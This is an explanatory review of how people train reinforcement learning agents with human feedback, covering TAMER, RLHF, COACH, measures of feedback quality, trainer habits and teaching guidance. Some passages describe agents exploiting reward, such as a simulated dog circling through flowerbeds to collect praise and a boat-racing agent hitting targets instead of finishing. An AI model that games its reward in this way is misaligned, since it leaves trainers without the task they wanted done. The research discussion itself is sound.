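# Preparing human trainers, showing them the agent's state, and designing feedback interfaces

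## How people train agents, and what good feedback is

In interactive reinforcement learning, a computer program or robot, called the agent, learns a task from a person who watches it and judges what it does. This person, the trainer, may reward the agent, criticise it, or say which of two stretches of its behaviour was better. The agent changes its behaviour to fit these judgements, so what it learns depends on how good they are. Researchers can try to get better results by improving the learning algorithm. They can also try to improve the judgements without changing the algorithm, by preparing the trainer beforehand, showing the trainer more of what the agent has learned or is about to do, or redesigning the buttons, questions and screens used to collect feedback.

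### A session of Tetris

In an early experiment, Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people train an agent to play Tetris. While each piece fell, the trainer could judge where the agent had put the previous one. Trainers pressed p to approve or n to disapprove, and could press a key repeatedly for stronger feedback or give none at all. The session took about 15 minutes, and nobody told the trainers how the agent learned.

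The state is the arrangement of blocks on the board and the piece now falling. An action is putting that piece in a particular place, and the policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Ordinarily, a programmer would also write a reward function, which defines the task by assigning a number to each step (for example, one point for every row cleared), and the agent would look for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Knox and Stone removed the reward function, so the agent has only the key presses to learn from.

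TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) assumes that the trainer's key presses reflect a function H(s, a), the reward this person would give for action a in state s. The agent does not know H, so it estimates H from the key presses and, in every state, takes the action with the highest estimate. The first version, presented in *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), describes the board with 22 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). To predict the reward for a placement, the agent calculates how much the placement would change each feature, multiplies each change by that feature's weight, and adds up the results.

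Two features are enough to follow one update. Suppose the weight on holes is −0.21 and the weight on the height of the tallest column is −0.10. The agent stands an L-shaped piece on end, with the short arm hanging over the next column. That makes two holes and adds three rows to the tallest column, so the predicted reward was

(−0.21 × 2) + (−0.10 × 3) = −0.72.

The trainer dislikes the move and presses n twice, a reward of −2. The error is the reward given minus the reward predicted: −2 − (−0.72) = −1.28. Each weight now moves by the step size times the error times the change in its feature. With a step size of 0.01, the new weights are

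holes: −0.21 + 0.01 × (−1.28) × 2 = −0.2356

height: −0.10 + 0.01 × (−1.28) × 3 = −0.1384.

The next piece is a square, which can go in two places. The first placement makes a hole and leaves the tallest column unchanged. The second makes no hole but adds two rows to the tallest column. With the old weights, the agent would have predicted −0.21 for the first and −0.20 for the second, and avoided the hole. With the new weights, it predicts −0.24 and −0.28, so it makes the hole. If the holes annoyed the trainer, a correct press has taught the agent the wrong lesson, because the rule adjusts each weight according to how much its feature changed. Further presses on placements that increase only holes or only height would correct this.

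The agent leaves its estimates unchanged when the trainer presses nothing, since the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. The agent also does not need to experiment at random, because disapproval lowers the estimate for an action until another action has a higher one. The estimates do not have to match H in size, because the policy is the same as long as they rank the actions in the same order as H does.

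TAMER also ignores later reward. A standard reinforcement learner adds up all the reward it expects in future, whereas a TAMER agent considers only the reward for its next action, because the trainer is assumed to have already judged that action by where it will lead. The method depends on that foresight. In grid-world simulations in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), a TAMER agent performed poorly when its feedback was plain step-by-step reward that did not account for later consequences, while two rival algorithms learned the task.

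With real trainers it worked quickly. Agents trained by nine people cleared about 66 rows a game by the third game. The closest program that learned without a trainer needed 120 games to reach 50 rows. Others eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but only after thousands of games. Knox and Stone also had 19 people train agents on Mountain Car, a task where a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Agents from the five best trainers beat every version of a standard learning algorithm that Knox and Stone tried. Agents from the five worst did somewhat worse than the better-tuned version. Some of the gap between the two groups must be luck, because Knox and Stone picked the best and worst trainers by their results, but the agents all ran the same algorithm.

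### Learning from comparisons

A trainer cannot give feedback on every action of an agent that needs thousands of hours of practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore learns a reward function from a limited number of judgements and lets the agent practise against it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the trainer watches two segments, which are clips of the agent's behaviour one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network learns to assign a reward to every step so that the preferred clip tends to have the higher total. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise this predicted reward, and the new policy produces new clips to compare. Comparison, reward learning and policy training all run at the same time.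 Agents learned simulated robot tasks from 700 comparisons and Atari games from 5,500, with each comparison taking three to five seconds.

The fitting step relies on a preference model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces choices. Unlike TAMER's H, the learned number is a reward for one step. The reinforcement learning algorithm accounts for later consequences, which TAMER leaves to the trainer.

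For a language model, the segments are two answers to the same prompt, and the trainer is usually called a rater. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out three steps for RLHF: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. In early 2023, most of the interest in this stage of training was in RLHF, which is now one component alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains. These methods still need preferences, and collecting them remains a bottleneck according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback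 via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025).

### Measures of good feedback

Feedback is correct when it agrees with what the task demands, and consistent when the trainer judges the same behaviour the same way each time. A trainer who always rewards tall towers in Tetris gives consistent but incorrect feedback. Researchers can measure consistency by asking the trainer the same question twice. Correctness is harder to measure because it requires a reference, and none exists when a person's taste is the only standard. Games are convenient for experiments because the score can stand in for what the trainer should want.

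Coverage is the range of situations that the feedback deals with. The Tetris example went wrong because its feedback covered only one placement, which could not separate holes from height. Poor coverage may also have affected Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments. On most of the games, training on human comparisons often worked only about as well as training on 40% fewer comparisons from a program that always preferred the higher-scoring clip. They suggest that people made mistakes (a failure of correctness), that different contractors judged differently (consistency), and that contractors worked at uneven rates, so their answers bunched up in a narrow part of the game (coverage). The experiment could not separate these possible causes. Feedback also has to cover the new situations an agent reaches as it learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start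 of training, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

Timing matters because the agent has to connect each piece of feedback to the behaviour the trainer was judging. Tetris pieces fall slowly enough for that, but in Mountain Car the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so feedback meant for one action arrives several actions later.

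The remaining measures are the quantity of feedback, which is easy to count, and the performance of the resulting policy, which is what the other measures are for. One would expect them to rise together, since more feedback gives the agent more to learn from. In an experiment with 79 people, *How humans teach agents*, by Knox, Glass and colleagues, tried to exploit this by having a Tetris agent misbehave to get more feedback. In one group, the agent always made the placement it rated highest. In the second, it made worse placements whenever its trainer gave less feedback. In the third, it misbehaved on a schedule copied from someone else's session, whatever its own trainer did. Both kinds of misbehaving agent learned to play significantly worse than the well-behaved one.

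It is less clear whether the attention-seeking agent got more feedback. Across the full groups, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly. The attention-seeking agent drew more feedback only among trainers whose agents played reasonably well, and that difference was marginal (p < 0.1, with ten people in the group). *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) gives better evidence that more feedback can come with worse performance. Displaying the agent's uncertainty drew the most feedback from trainers but produced worse agents. Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for their own result. Bad placements may have led trainers to give feedback that separates the mediocre from the terrible, which does not help an agent choose between its best two options. Or the trainers may have grown frustrated and judged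 less well.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller list of criteria for good feedback, as part of a conceptual framework that draws on a survey of 141 papers. The list covers the trainer's experience and how the interface works, as well as the needs of the learning algorithm.

| Criterion | Question | One way to measure it |
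|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Can trainers say what they mean? | Ask how satisfied they are, or see which type of feedback they choose |
| Ease | How much effort and time does an answer take? | Workload surveys, response times |
| Definiteness | Does the system record how sure the trainer was? | A confidence slider, signs of hesitation |
| Context independence | Would the answer change with other options on screen, or at another stage of training? | Vary the interface and log the circumstances |
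| Precision | Does the same behaviour get the same answer? | Repeat the question |
| Unbiasedness | Do the errors lean one way? | Compare with a reference set of known answers |
| Informativeness | How much does the answer improve the learned reward function? | Fall in the model's uncertainty, coverage, learning curves |

Consistency means the same thing as precision here. Feedback can be incorrect because it is imprecise, biased, or both. Collecting more answers averages out random errors but does not remove a bias that all the answers share. The criteria also conflict with one another. Metz and colleagues expect choices between observed behaviours to be the most consistent form of feedback, because the trainer has few options. They expect people to find demonstrations and descriptions more expressive, but these take more effort and leave more room for variation.

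### Why small error rates matter

*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) used simulation to test how much wrong advice a learner can tolerate. The trainers were programs that advised the learner which action to take next, rather than rewarding past actions. The learner was a simulated robot that had to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way as it went. It gained 1 point for finishing and lost 0.01 for each ordinary step. If it made a false move, such as reaching for the cup while still holding the sponge, it lost 1 point and the attempt ended. The trainers gave advice with a probability of one in four, and the researchers set how often that advice was right. They call this setting "consistency", but it is correctness in the terms used above.

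When the advice was right 75% of the time, learners did not do significantly better than learners with no advice, and their reward tended to fall slightly as the amount of advice increased. At 80%, they still behaved much like unadvised learners. At 95%, they came close to learners with perfect advice. When the advice was bad, learners that followed only a quarter of it did better than obedient ones.

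Raising the accuracy of advice from 80% to 95% makes a large difference because errors compound over a sequence of actions, and a single error can waste all the steps before it. As a rough calculation, suppose an attempt takes 20 steps, the agent gets advice on five of them, and any wrong advice makes the attempt fail. All five pieces of advice will be right in 33% of attempts if each is right 80% of the time (0.8⁵), and in 77% of attempts if each is right 95% of the time.

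The exact thresholds are specific to this task. Not every mistake was fatal even here, and a task that allowed recovery would tolerate more of them. A learner that takes rewards instead of orders probably would too. A TAMER agent with a small step size shifts its weights only slightly after one wrong press, and Christiano and colleagues built in the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. Consistent errors are harder to handle than random ones, because if a trainer misjudges the same kind of situation every time, the agent will learn the mistake as part of the task.

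Cruz and colleagues also found that the best performer was not the best teacher. One candidate trainer had scored 333 points in its own training by specialising in the shorter route through the task, while another had explored both routes and scored −13. Agents taught by the second trainer learned faster and earned more, because it had useful advice for most situations, whereas the specialist had never visited some of the places where its pupils got stuck. The difference was again coverage, which suggests that knowing the ideal way to do a task is not enough preparation for teaching it. The trainers were programs, however, so the same may not be true of people.

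### Where the trainer can be helped

An attempt to improve feedback works only if it changes what the trainer does and that change improves what the agent learns. A designer can intervene at three points, all of which occur in the Tetris and Mountain Car sessions.

Designers can prepare trainers before the session. One way is teaching guidance, or advice on how to train. After a first practice round, the experimenter advised the Tetris trainers to punish anything that belonged to a pattern they disliked. If the agent never did what they wanted, they were to punish more and reward less until it did, then reward it heavily. Trainers in Mountain Car first drove the car themselves until they knew what a nearly perfect run looked like, because Knox and Stone feared they would otherwise settle for an agent that was merely good enough. Even one line of instruction can affect what the agent learns.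 Christiano and colleagues asked people judging a four-legged simulated robot to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright", and the robot learned significantly better from their judgments than from those of a program that judged by score. The researchers attributed this to the instruction.

A designer can change what the trainer sees during the session. The Tetris trainers saw the board and a count of the reward they had just given, but not what the agent expected or planned to do next. Showing trainers this kind of information is called transparency. Knox and Stone advised other researchers that feedback will be better if the agent can communicate its action or intent, but they based this on experience and did not test it.

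The designer can also change which keys the trainer has, whether silence counts as an answer, and how long the clips run. Christiano and colleagues found that people shown very short clips spent most of their time working out what was going on. Longer clips gave the algorithm more information per comparison but less per frame. They chose the shortest clip length at which judging time grew linearly with length, and excluded from the data any pairs that people said they could not compare.

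## How untrained people give feedback

A learning algorithm has to assume something about what a trainer's feedback means. TAMER treats each key press as a judgment of the action the agent has just taken, and assumes that the trainer would judge that action the same way at any point in the session. Untrained people often mean something else, so the agent learns something they didn't intend to teach. Guidance, transparency and better controls have to improve on the feedback untrained people give.

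### Rewarding what should happen next

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. In their game, Sophie's Kitchen, the robot stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. It has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt. Trainers could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any moment by dragging the mouse up or down. If they started the drag on an object, the reward was supposed to be about that object.

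The robot learned by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates how much total reward will follow each action. Q-learning credits a reward to what has just happened, and the instructions also described rewards as feedback, so rewards attached to an object should have been for the object the robot had used last. For eight of the 18 people, fewer than half of these rewards were. Fifteen people also praised the empty bowl or the empty tray while it sat unused on the shelf, which makes no sense as feedback. Many explained in interviews that they were pointing out the object the robot should use next.

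The algorithm ignored the object labels, which were there only to show the researchers what people meant, and treated every reward alike. If the robot has just put down the eggs and the trainer praises the bowl, hoping the robot will pick it up, the praise instead raises the estimated value of putting down the eggs.

Some trainers realized that the labels did nothing and used them less as the session went on. Several said that object rewards "did not seem to be working". In a companion paper also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal modified the robot to accept guidance and found in a second study that it learned significantly better.

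### More praise than blame

On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards in Sophie's Kitchen were positive, although Q-learning gives −1 and +1 equal weight. The robot's progress cannot explain this imbalance, because most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest two reasons, but the experiment does not show which is right. People may have wanted to encourage the robot, and some said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on punishment because the robot did not visibly react to it.

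The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had also expected people to give less feedback as the novelty wore off. Trainers said that at some point they realised their feedback was helping, even though the robot showed no immediate response. A Q-learning agent behaves almost at random at first and then improves in jumps, so its trainer sees little early sign that the effort is worthwhile, even though early rewards help this kind of agent more than late ones.

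Despite these habits, 17 of the 18 people taught the robot to bake the cake. But they had some experience with machine learning, which they rated at 3.7 out of 7 on average, a level the researchers considered high.

### Praising improvement

Sophie's trainers adapted to the robot as it changed. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on how the learner had behaved before. They asked people to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They described the dog as already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each trainer watched the dog behave as described for two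 rounds. In the third round, every dog took the long route.

All three groups judged the same first step, on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats). TAMER predicts reward from the situation and the action alone, so it would predict similar scores from each group. But people tended to reward the step when the dog had previously behaved badly and punish it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

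A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from state s onward. The advantage is positive when the action is better than the agent's usual behaviour and negative when it is worse. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 2, the long route 6 and the shortest permitted route 8. The table compares the advantage of switching to the long route with the feedback people gave.

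| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the long route | Mean feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 6 − 2 = 4 | 9.8 |
| Alright | 6 − 6 = 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | 6 − 8 = −2 | −10.8 |

The advantage matches the sign of the feedback for the bad dog and the good dog. It does not fit the alright dog, which should have received feedback near zero but got the lowest mean, though the difference between the alright and good groups was not significant. Perhaps people were also comparing the dog with the ideal route, or were annoyed that it had not improved. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's current policy, but weaker evidence that it follows the advantage formula.

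The formula also implies that praise should decrease as a good habit forms. If the dog takes the long route half the time and crosses the green squares the other half, its usual behaviour is worth 4 and the long route has an advantage of 2. Once it takes the long route 90% of the time, its usual behaviour is worth 5.6 and the advantage is only 0.4.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around this idea. It changes the policy directly, without first learning to predict the trainer's reward:

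change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The policy depends on a set of numbers θ, and π(s, a) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. The trainer's feedback is f, and α is the step size. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps an action from becoming more likely merely because the agent takes it often and so gets more feedback on it. Praise makes an action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change to θ would improve.

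Adding the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state does not change COACH's average update. A trainer who rates every action a little too generously, which is one simple form of the bias towards praise, should therefore do no lasting harm.

TAMER can go wrong when praise fades, because it learns to predict how much praise each action will get. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. Suppose the robot predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 4 for moving. A reward of 1 for staying would make TAMER lower its prediction for staying, possibly below 4, and the robot would then choose to move. Under COACH, any reward for staying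 makes staying more likely.

The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the kinds of feedback that COACH was designed for. Someone unfamiliar with the advantage function might not get such good results.

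### Praise as a message

An agent that maximises total reward can run into a different problem, even if its trainer judges every step sensibly. Imagine a dog in a yard divided into a three-by-three grid. It starts in the bottom left corner, and a path runs up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner. The other four squares are flowerbeds. The trainer praises the dog (+0.5) for each step along the path towards the house and for leaving the flowerbeds, scolds it (−0.5) for any step that ends in a flowerbed, and gives it treats (+1) for entering the house.

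If the dog walks straight to the house, it earns three praises and the treats, 2.5 points in total, and the session ends. But it can also leave the path one square before the house and return to the start through the flowerbeds.

| Step | Where the dog goes | Feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Up the path to the corner | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Right, to the square next to the house | +0.5 | 1.5 |
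| 4 | Down into a flowerbed | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | Down, still in the flowerbeds | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Left, back to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

Each lap earns 1 point, so after three laps the dog has earned more than it would have by going home. A reinforcement learner discovers this gradually. Praise on the path raises the estimated value of being at the start, which raises the value of the scolded steps that lead back there. Suppose the agent discounts future reward by 1% per step. Next to the house, going in is worth 1 point, while stepping into the flowerbed and circling forever is worth about 16, so the agent never goes in.

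Untrained people can create positive reward cycles, in which an agent keeps collecting reward by repeating actions instead of finishing the task. Careful programmers create them too. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes a boat-racing agent that hit targets along the course for points instead of heading for the finish.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used the same yard to test whether ordinary trainers create reward cycles. In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate steps, each by a different dog, on a scale from −1 to +1. The feedback of 36 people contained at least one cycle, and the six-step lap in the table earned 1.20 points on average. People seemed to understand what the feedback would be worth to a dog, since 35 of them said that a dog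 would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to communicate. In their view, praise means "that was the right thing to do", and the trainer expects the learner to work out the rest of the task. One group of 15 people fitted this description well, rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 mostly judged the square the dog stepped onto, and praised it for walking on the path even when it was heading away from the house. The dog could therefore earn praise at every step by pacing back and forth between two squares. Most of these people had understood the task, since only five did not mention the house when describing it beforehand. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the experiment, found only one person whose feedback followed the pattern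 that suits a reward-maximising agent.

The cycles shrank when trainers worked with a single dog and watched it learn. After the dog had improved over several simulated days, including two perfect ones, the six-step lap still earned 0.67 points. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the lap earned 0.19 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Trainers praised the correct steps less, but they did not stop.

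The dogs in those experiments followed a script. Ho and colleagues then ran three experiments, each with 180 people, in which the agent learned from the trainer's feedback over ten simulated days. Some agents maximised total reward. Others treated the feedback as evidence about which policy the trainer had in mind, and gave more weight to policies that would explain it. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but were much more successful at teaching the second kind to finish the task. Among the reward maximisers, those that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to train.

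The trainers did not reduce their praise for the steps along the path in response. In one experiment they gave slightly larger rewards to the agents that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting those rewards. The results were similar when the learner was a child called Alex who had to keep off a white carpet.

The damage depends on how far ahead the agent looks, which may help explain why Sophie's trainers did so well with a reward-maximising agent. Sophie discounted future reward by 25% per step. At that rate, stepping into the flowerbed next to the house in the example above is worth less than a tenth of a point, so the agent takes the treats. Ho and colleagues' experiments also used a tiny yard and did not test how people teach a learner they believe is a robot.

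### Acting differently because an AI is learning

Some AI systems learn from people's choices, on the assumption that people choose as they normally would. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this assumption with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The five experiments each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from WashU, the researchers' university. Participants responded to offers from people or from an AI, and the researchers told some of them that their responses would train an AI.

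Those people changed their behaviour to teach the AI to be fair. They were willing to give up reward to do so, as the title of an earlier paper by the same team, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), indicates. The change persisted after they stopped training an AI, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a new habit.

Whether this change in behaviour spoils the data depends on what the data is for. An AI meant to predict how people bargain would learn from unusual behaviour. An AI meant to make fair offers might learn more from these choices than from ordinary ones, although other trainers could teach it something worse. Because the change persists, people who have trained an AI before may no longer behave normally, which is a problem in either case. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three further experiments with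 the game, which examined whether people make such changes intuitively, following social norms, or deliberately, for personal gain. The answer matters for preparing trainers, because instructions can probably change a deliberate strategy more easily than an intuition.

### Changing the algorithm or helping the trainer

For reward cycles, the evidence favours changing the algorithm. The trainers in Ho and colleagues' experiments had ten simulated days to notice the problem and expected a bonus if the learner did well, yet they kept rewarding the steps the learner exploited. Adapting to a reward maximiser also becomes harder as tasks grow. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, point out that the trainer must punish enough wrong moves to stop every detour from earning a net reward, and a complicated task has many detours.

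TAMER avoids the cycle in the yard because it chooses each action based only on the next reward. Next to the house, it goes in, because going in earns +1 and the flowerbed earns −0.5. But TAMER would have trouble with the 16 people who praised any step onto the path. It would predict about the same reward for walking in either direction, so it might wander until it reached the house by chance. COACH would do no better, because equal praise for both directions would not, on average, push it toward either one.

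A reward of +1 from a trainer could mean that the action was correct, that it was better than usual, or that the robot should pick up the bowl next. An algorithm that receives only the number cannot distinguish these meanings, and no single interpretation will fit every trainer. This is a reason to give trainers a separate control for each meaning, or to tell them how the agent will interpret the reward.

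People can sometimes adapt without being told. Sophie's trainers stopped giving object rewards, but they only had to notice that these rewards had no effect. The dog's trainers would have had to work out that their own praise was drawing the dog away from the house. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that agents should reveal more of their internal state, and the robot's gaze is one way to do so.

Instructing trainers might help even when the agent is a reward maximiser. Ho and colleagues programmed a simulated trainer that gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and moderate punishments for entering the flowerbeds or walking backwards. It gave no praise along the way and taught every algorithm in the study. One could explain this strategy to a person in a sentence or two, but the researchers did not give it to their human trainers, so we don't know whether people would have followed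 it.

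## Teaching people how to teach

People can follow instructions on how to teach a machine learner, at least when the learner is simple. *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) proposed preparing people with teaching guidance, a set of instructions for one particular kind of learner. A researcher first works out the best possible lesson for that learner, then turns the method into instructions that a lay person can follow without knowing how the learning algorithm works. The instructions stay the same whatever the person wants to teach, so the researcher has to write them only once for each kind of learner.

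Cakmak and Thomaz worked with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into groups. Suppose a classifier has to learn the temperature above which a fridge should sound an alarm. It places the cut-off somewhere between the warmest example labelled "no alarm" and the coldest one labelled "alarm". Random examples narrow this gap slowly, but a teacher who knows that the cut-off is 8 degrees can show the classifier 7.9 and 8.1 and stop. But in an earlier experiment that Cakmak and Thomaz cite, nobody taught a cut-off this way, and most people started from the two ends of the range.

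### The shortest possible lesson

The teaching dimension measures how short a lesson can be. For a single concept, it is the smallest number of labelled examples that leaves the learner with that concept and no other. For a whole class of concepts, it is the number needed for the hardest one:

TD(C) = max |τ*(c)| over all concepts c in C

Here τ*(c) is the shortest sequence of examples that identifies c, and |τ*(c)| is its length.

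Cakmak and Thomaz used cartoon faces with 16 features, each with two possible values. A concept requires particular values for certain features, and a face belongs to the concept only if it has them all. An angry face, for example, has eyebrows with raised outer ends and a downturned mouth, and the other 14 features do not matter. The learner starts with every possible concept and discards those that conflict with an example. A concept can require either value of a feature or ignore the feature, so there are 3¹⁶ possible concepts, or about 43 million.

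If there are n features and r of them matter, the shortest lesson has min(n + 1, r + 2) examples. For the angry face that is min(17, 4), so four examples are enough.

| Example | What the learner can rule out | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| An angry face | Rules that require a value this face lacks | 65,536 |
| An angry face with the other 14 features reversed | Rules in which any of those 14 features matters | 4 |
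| The same face with the eyebrows changed, labelled "not angry" | Rules that ignore the eyebrows | 2 |
| The same face with only the mouth changed, labelled "not angry" | The rule that only the eyebrows matter | 1 |

The r + 2 examples in the formula are two faces that fit the concept and one near miss for each of the r features that matter. If all n features matter, only one face fits, so the lesson needs n + 1 examples. The hardest concepts in this class need 17 examples, so the class's teaching dimension is 17.

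Untaught teachers often changed one feature at a time. This learner needs 14 such faces to learn what it could learn from the second face in the table alone. The approach makes more sense with a human pupil, who might lose track if several features changed at once.

### How well people follow instructions

In the first of four online experiments, 160 people taught a face concept to a cartoon robot. The faces had 8 or 16 features, of which between two and eight mattered. Half the teachers got no guidance beyond the promise of a bonus for whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples. The other half got step-by-step instructions: show one face that fits the concept, reverse every feature that doesn't matter and show the result, then change one feature that matters and show that. They were then to restore that feature and repeat the last step for each of the other features that mattered.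 The interface highlighted the features that mattered and labelled each face correctly, so the teachers only had to choose good examples.

Without guidance, 17 of 80 people gave the robot enough information to identify the concept fully, one of them with the fewest possible examples. With guidance, 41 of 80 did so, 17 of them with the fewest possible examples. The guided teachers also finished sooner. At the point where a perfect teacher would have finished, the robot's average accuracy was 0.39 without guidance and 0.82 with it. The robot answered "not sure" unless all its remaining rules agreed, so its accuracy was lower than it would have been if it had guessed.

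Only 17 of the 80 guided teachers followed the steps perfectly, yet 57 reported no problem, so at least 40 made mistakes without realising it. The near misses caused most of the trouble, because people had to restore the face each time and remember which features they had already changed. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest an interface that saves earlier examples. The teacher and learner could also share the work, with the teacher showing the two faces that fit and the learner asking about the remaining features one at a time. This lesson would still be the shortest possible, and people would only do the part they found easy.

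The second experiment replaced the steps with a rule of thumb. Cakmak and Thomaz told 40 people to show angry faces that differed as much as possible, and other faces that were almost angry. The rule describes every example in the shortest lesson, but leaves out how many to show and in what order. The robot learned faster than from unguided teachers, but more slowly than from teachers who had the steps. Some people asked how many faces they should show or when the task ended. When eight features mattered, people given the rule took slightly longer than people with no guidance.

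For most learners, however, nobody has worked out an optimal lesson that can be written as steps. The other two experiments used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new item the same label as the most similar example it has seen. In the third, 40 people taught it to tell photographs of polar bears from those of other animals by colour. Half of them were guided to choose photographs that were easy to confuse. Their classifiers were more accurate after five examples (p = 0.046), but there were only 50 photographs, and both groups' classifiers ended up nearly perfect. Several guided teachers chose a panda, which resembles a polar bear to a person but not to a program that compares colours. People apply a rule of thumb using their own sense of similarity, which may differ from the learner's.

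In the fourth, 40 people drew Greek letters with a mouse to teach a classifier to recognise alpha. The guided half drew near misses, and their final classifiers were significantly more accurate. Drawing examples is harder than picking them from a set, so this is the better evidence that a rule of thumb can help.

### From examples to rewards

Cakmak and Thomaz's teachers chose the examples and did not have to worry about the labels. By contrast, when a person trains an agent with rewards, the agent's policy largely determines which situations come up, and the trainer decides how to judge them. The trainer cannot simply present a near miss, but can watch for informative moments, such as a Tetris placement that makes a hole without adding height.

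The trainer also has to know how the agent will use a judgement. The same praise has different effects on TAMER, COACH and an agent that maximises total reward, whereas a classifier's label has one meaning. The formula for the faces does not apply either, because it assumes a fixed list of possible rules and no wrong labels. Cakmak and Thomaz leave open how best to teach a reinforcement learner. They do cite a separate experiment in which guidance had similar benefits for inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent infers a reward function from examples of behaviour.

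The general approach of finding out what helps the learner and then telling the trainer does carry over. Researchers have also tried it with preferences, by training people to choose the way the algorithm's preference model assumes they do. But to give good feedback, a trainer has to know the task and the controls as well as the learner, and may need practice in which someone or something corrects their mistakes. Much of the evidence on these kinds of preparation comes from demonstrations, in which a person shows a robot what to do, often by moving its arm.

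### Knowing the task and the controls

Practising a task first, as Knox and Stone's Mountain Car trainers did, does not necessarily show a person how to teach it. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, recruited 36 workers at a horticultural site to teach a robot arm to remove plants from a tray. The workers were experts at sorting plants, but some gave several demonstrations in one part of the tray or stopped before covering the whole tray. Expertise did not guarantee coverage for the specialist program that Cruz and colleagues tested either.

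Instructions on the controls solve a more basic problem. In *Teaching People How to Teach Robots*, Cakmak and Takayama (2014) left 30 people alone with a two-armed robot that recorded poses. Users moved its arms by hand and gave it spoken commands such as "save pose". Everyone had a one-page manual. Ten people also had a written tutorial, and another ten had a video of under four minutes that showed someone working through the same tutorial. The table shows how many of the ten people in each group succeeded at each skill.

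| Material | Move a bottle | Take a bottle from a shelf | Pass a bottle between hands | Fold a towel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Manual and tutorial | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Manual and video | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

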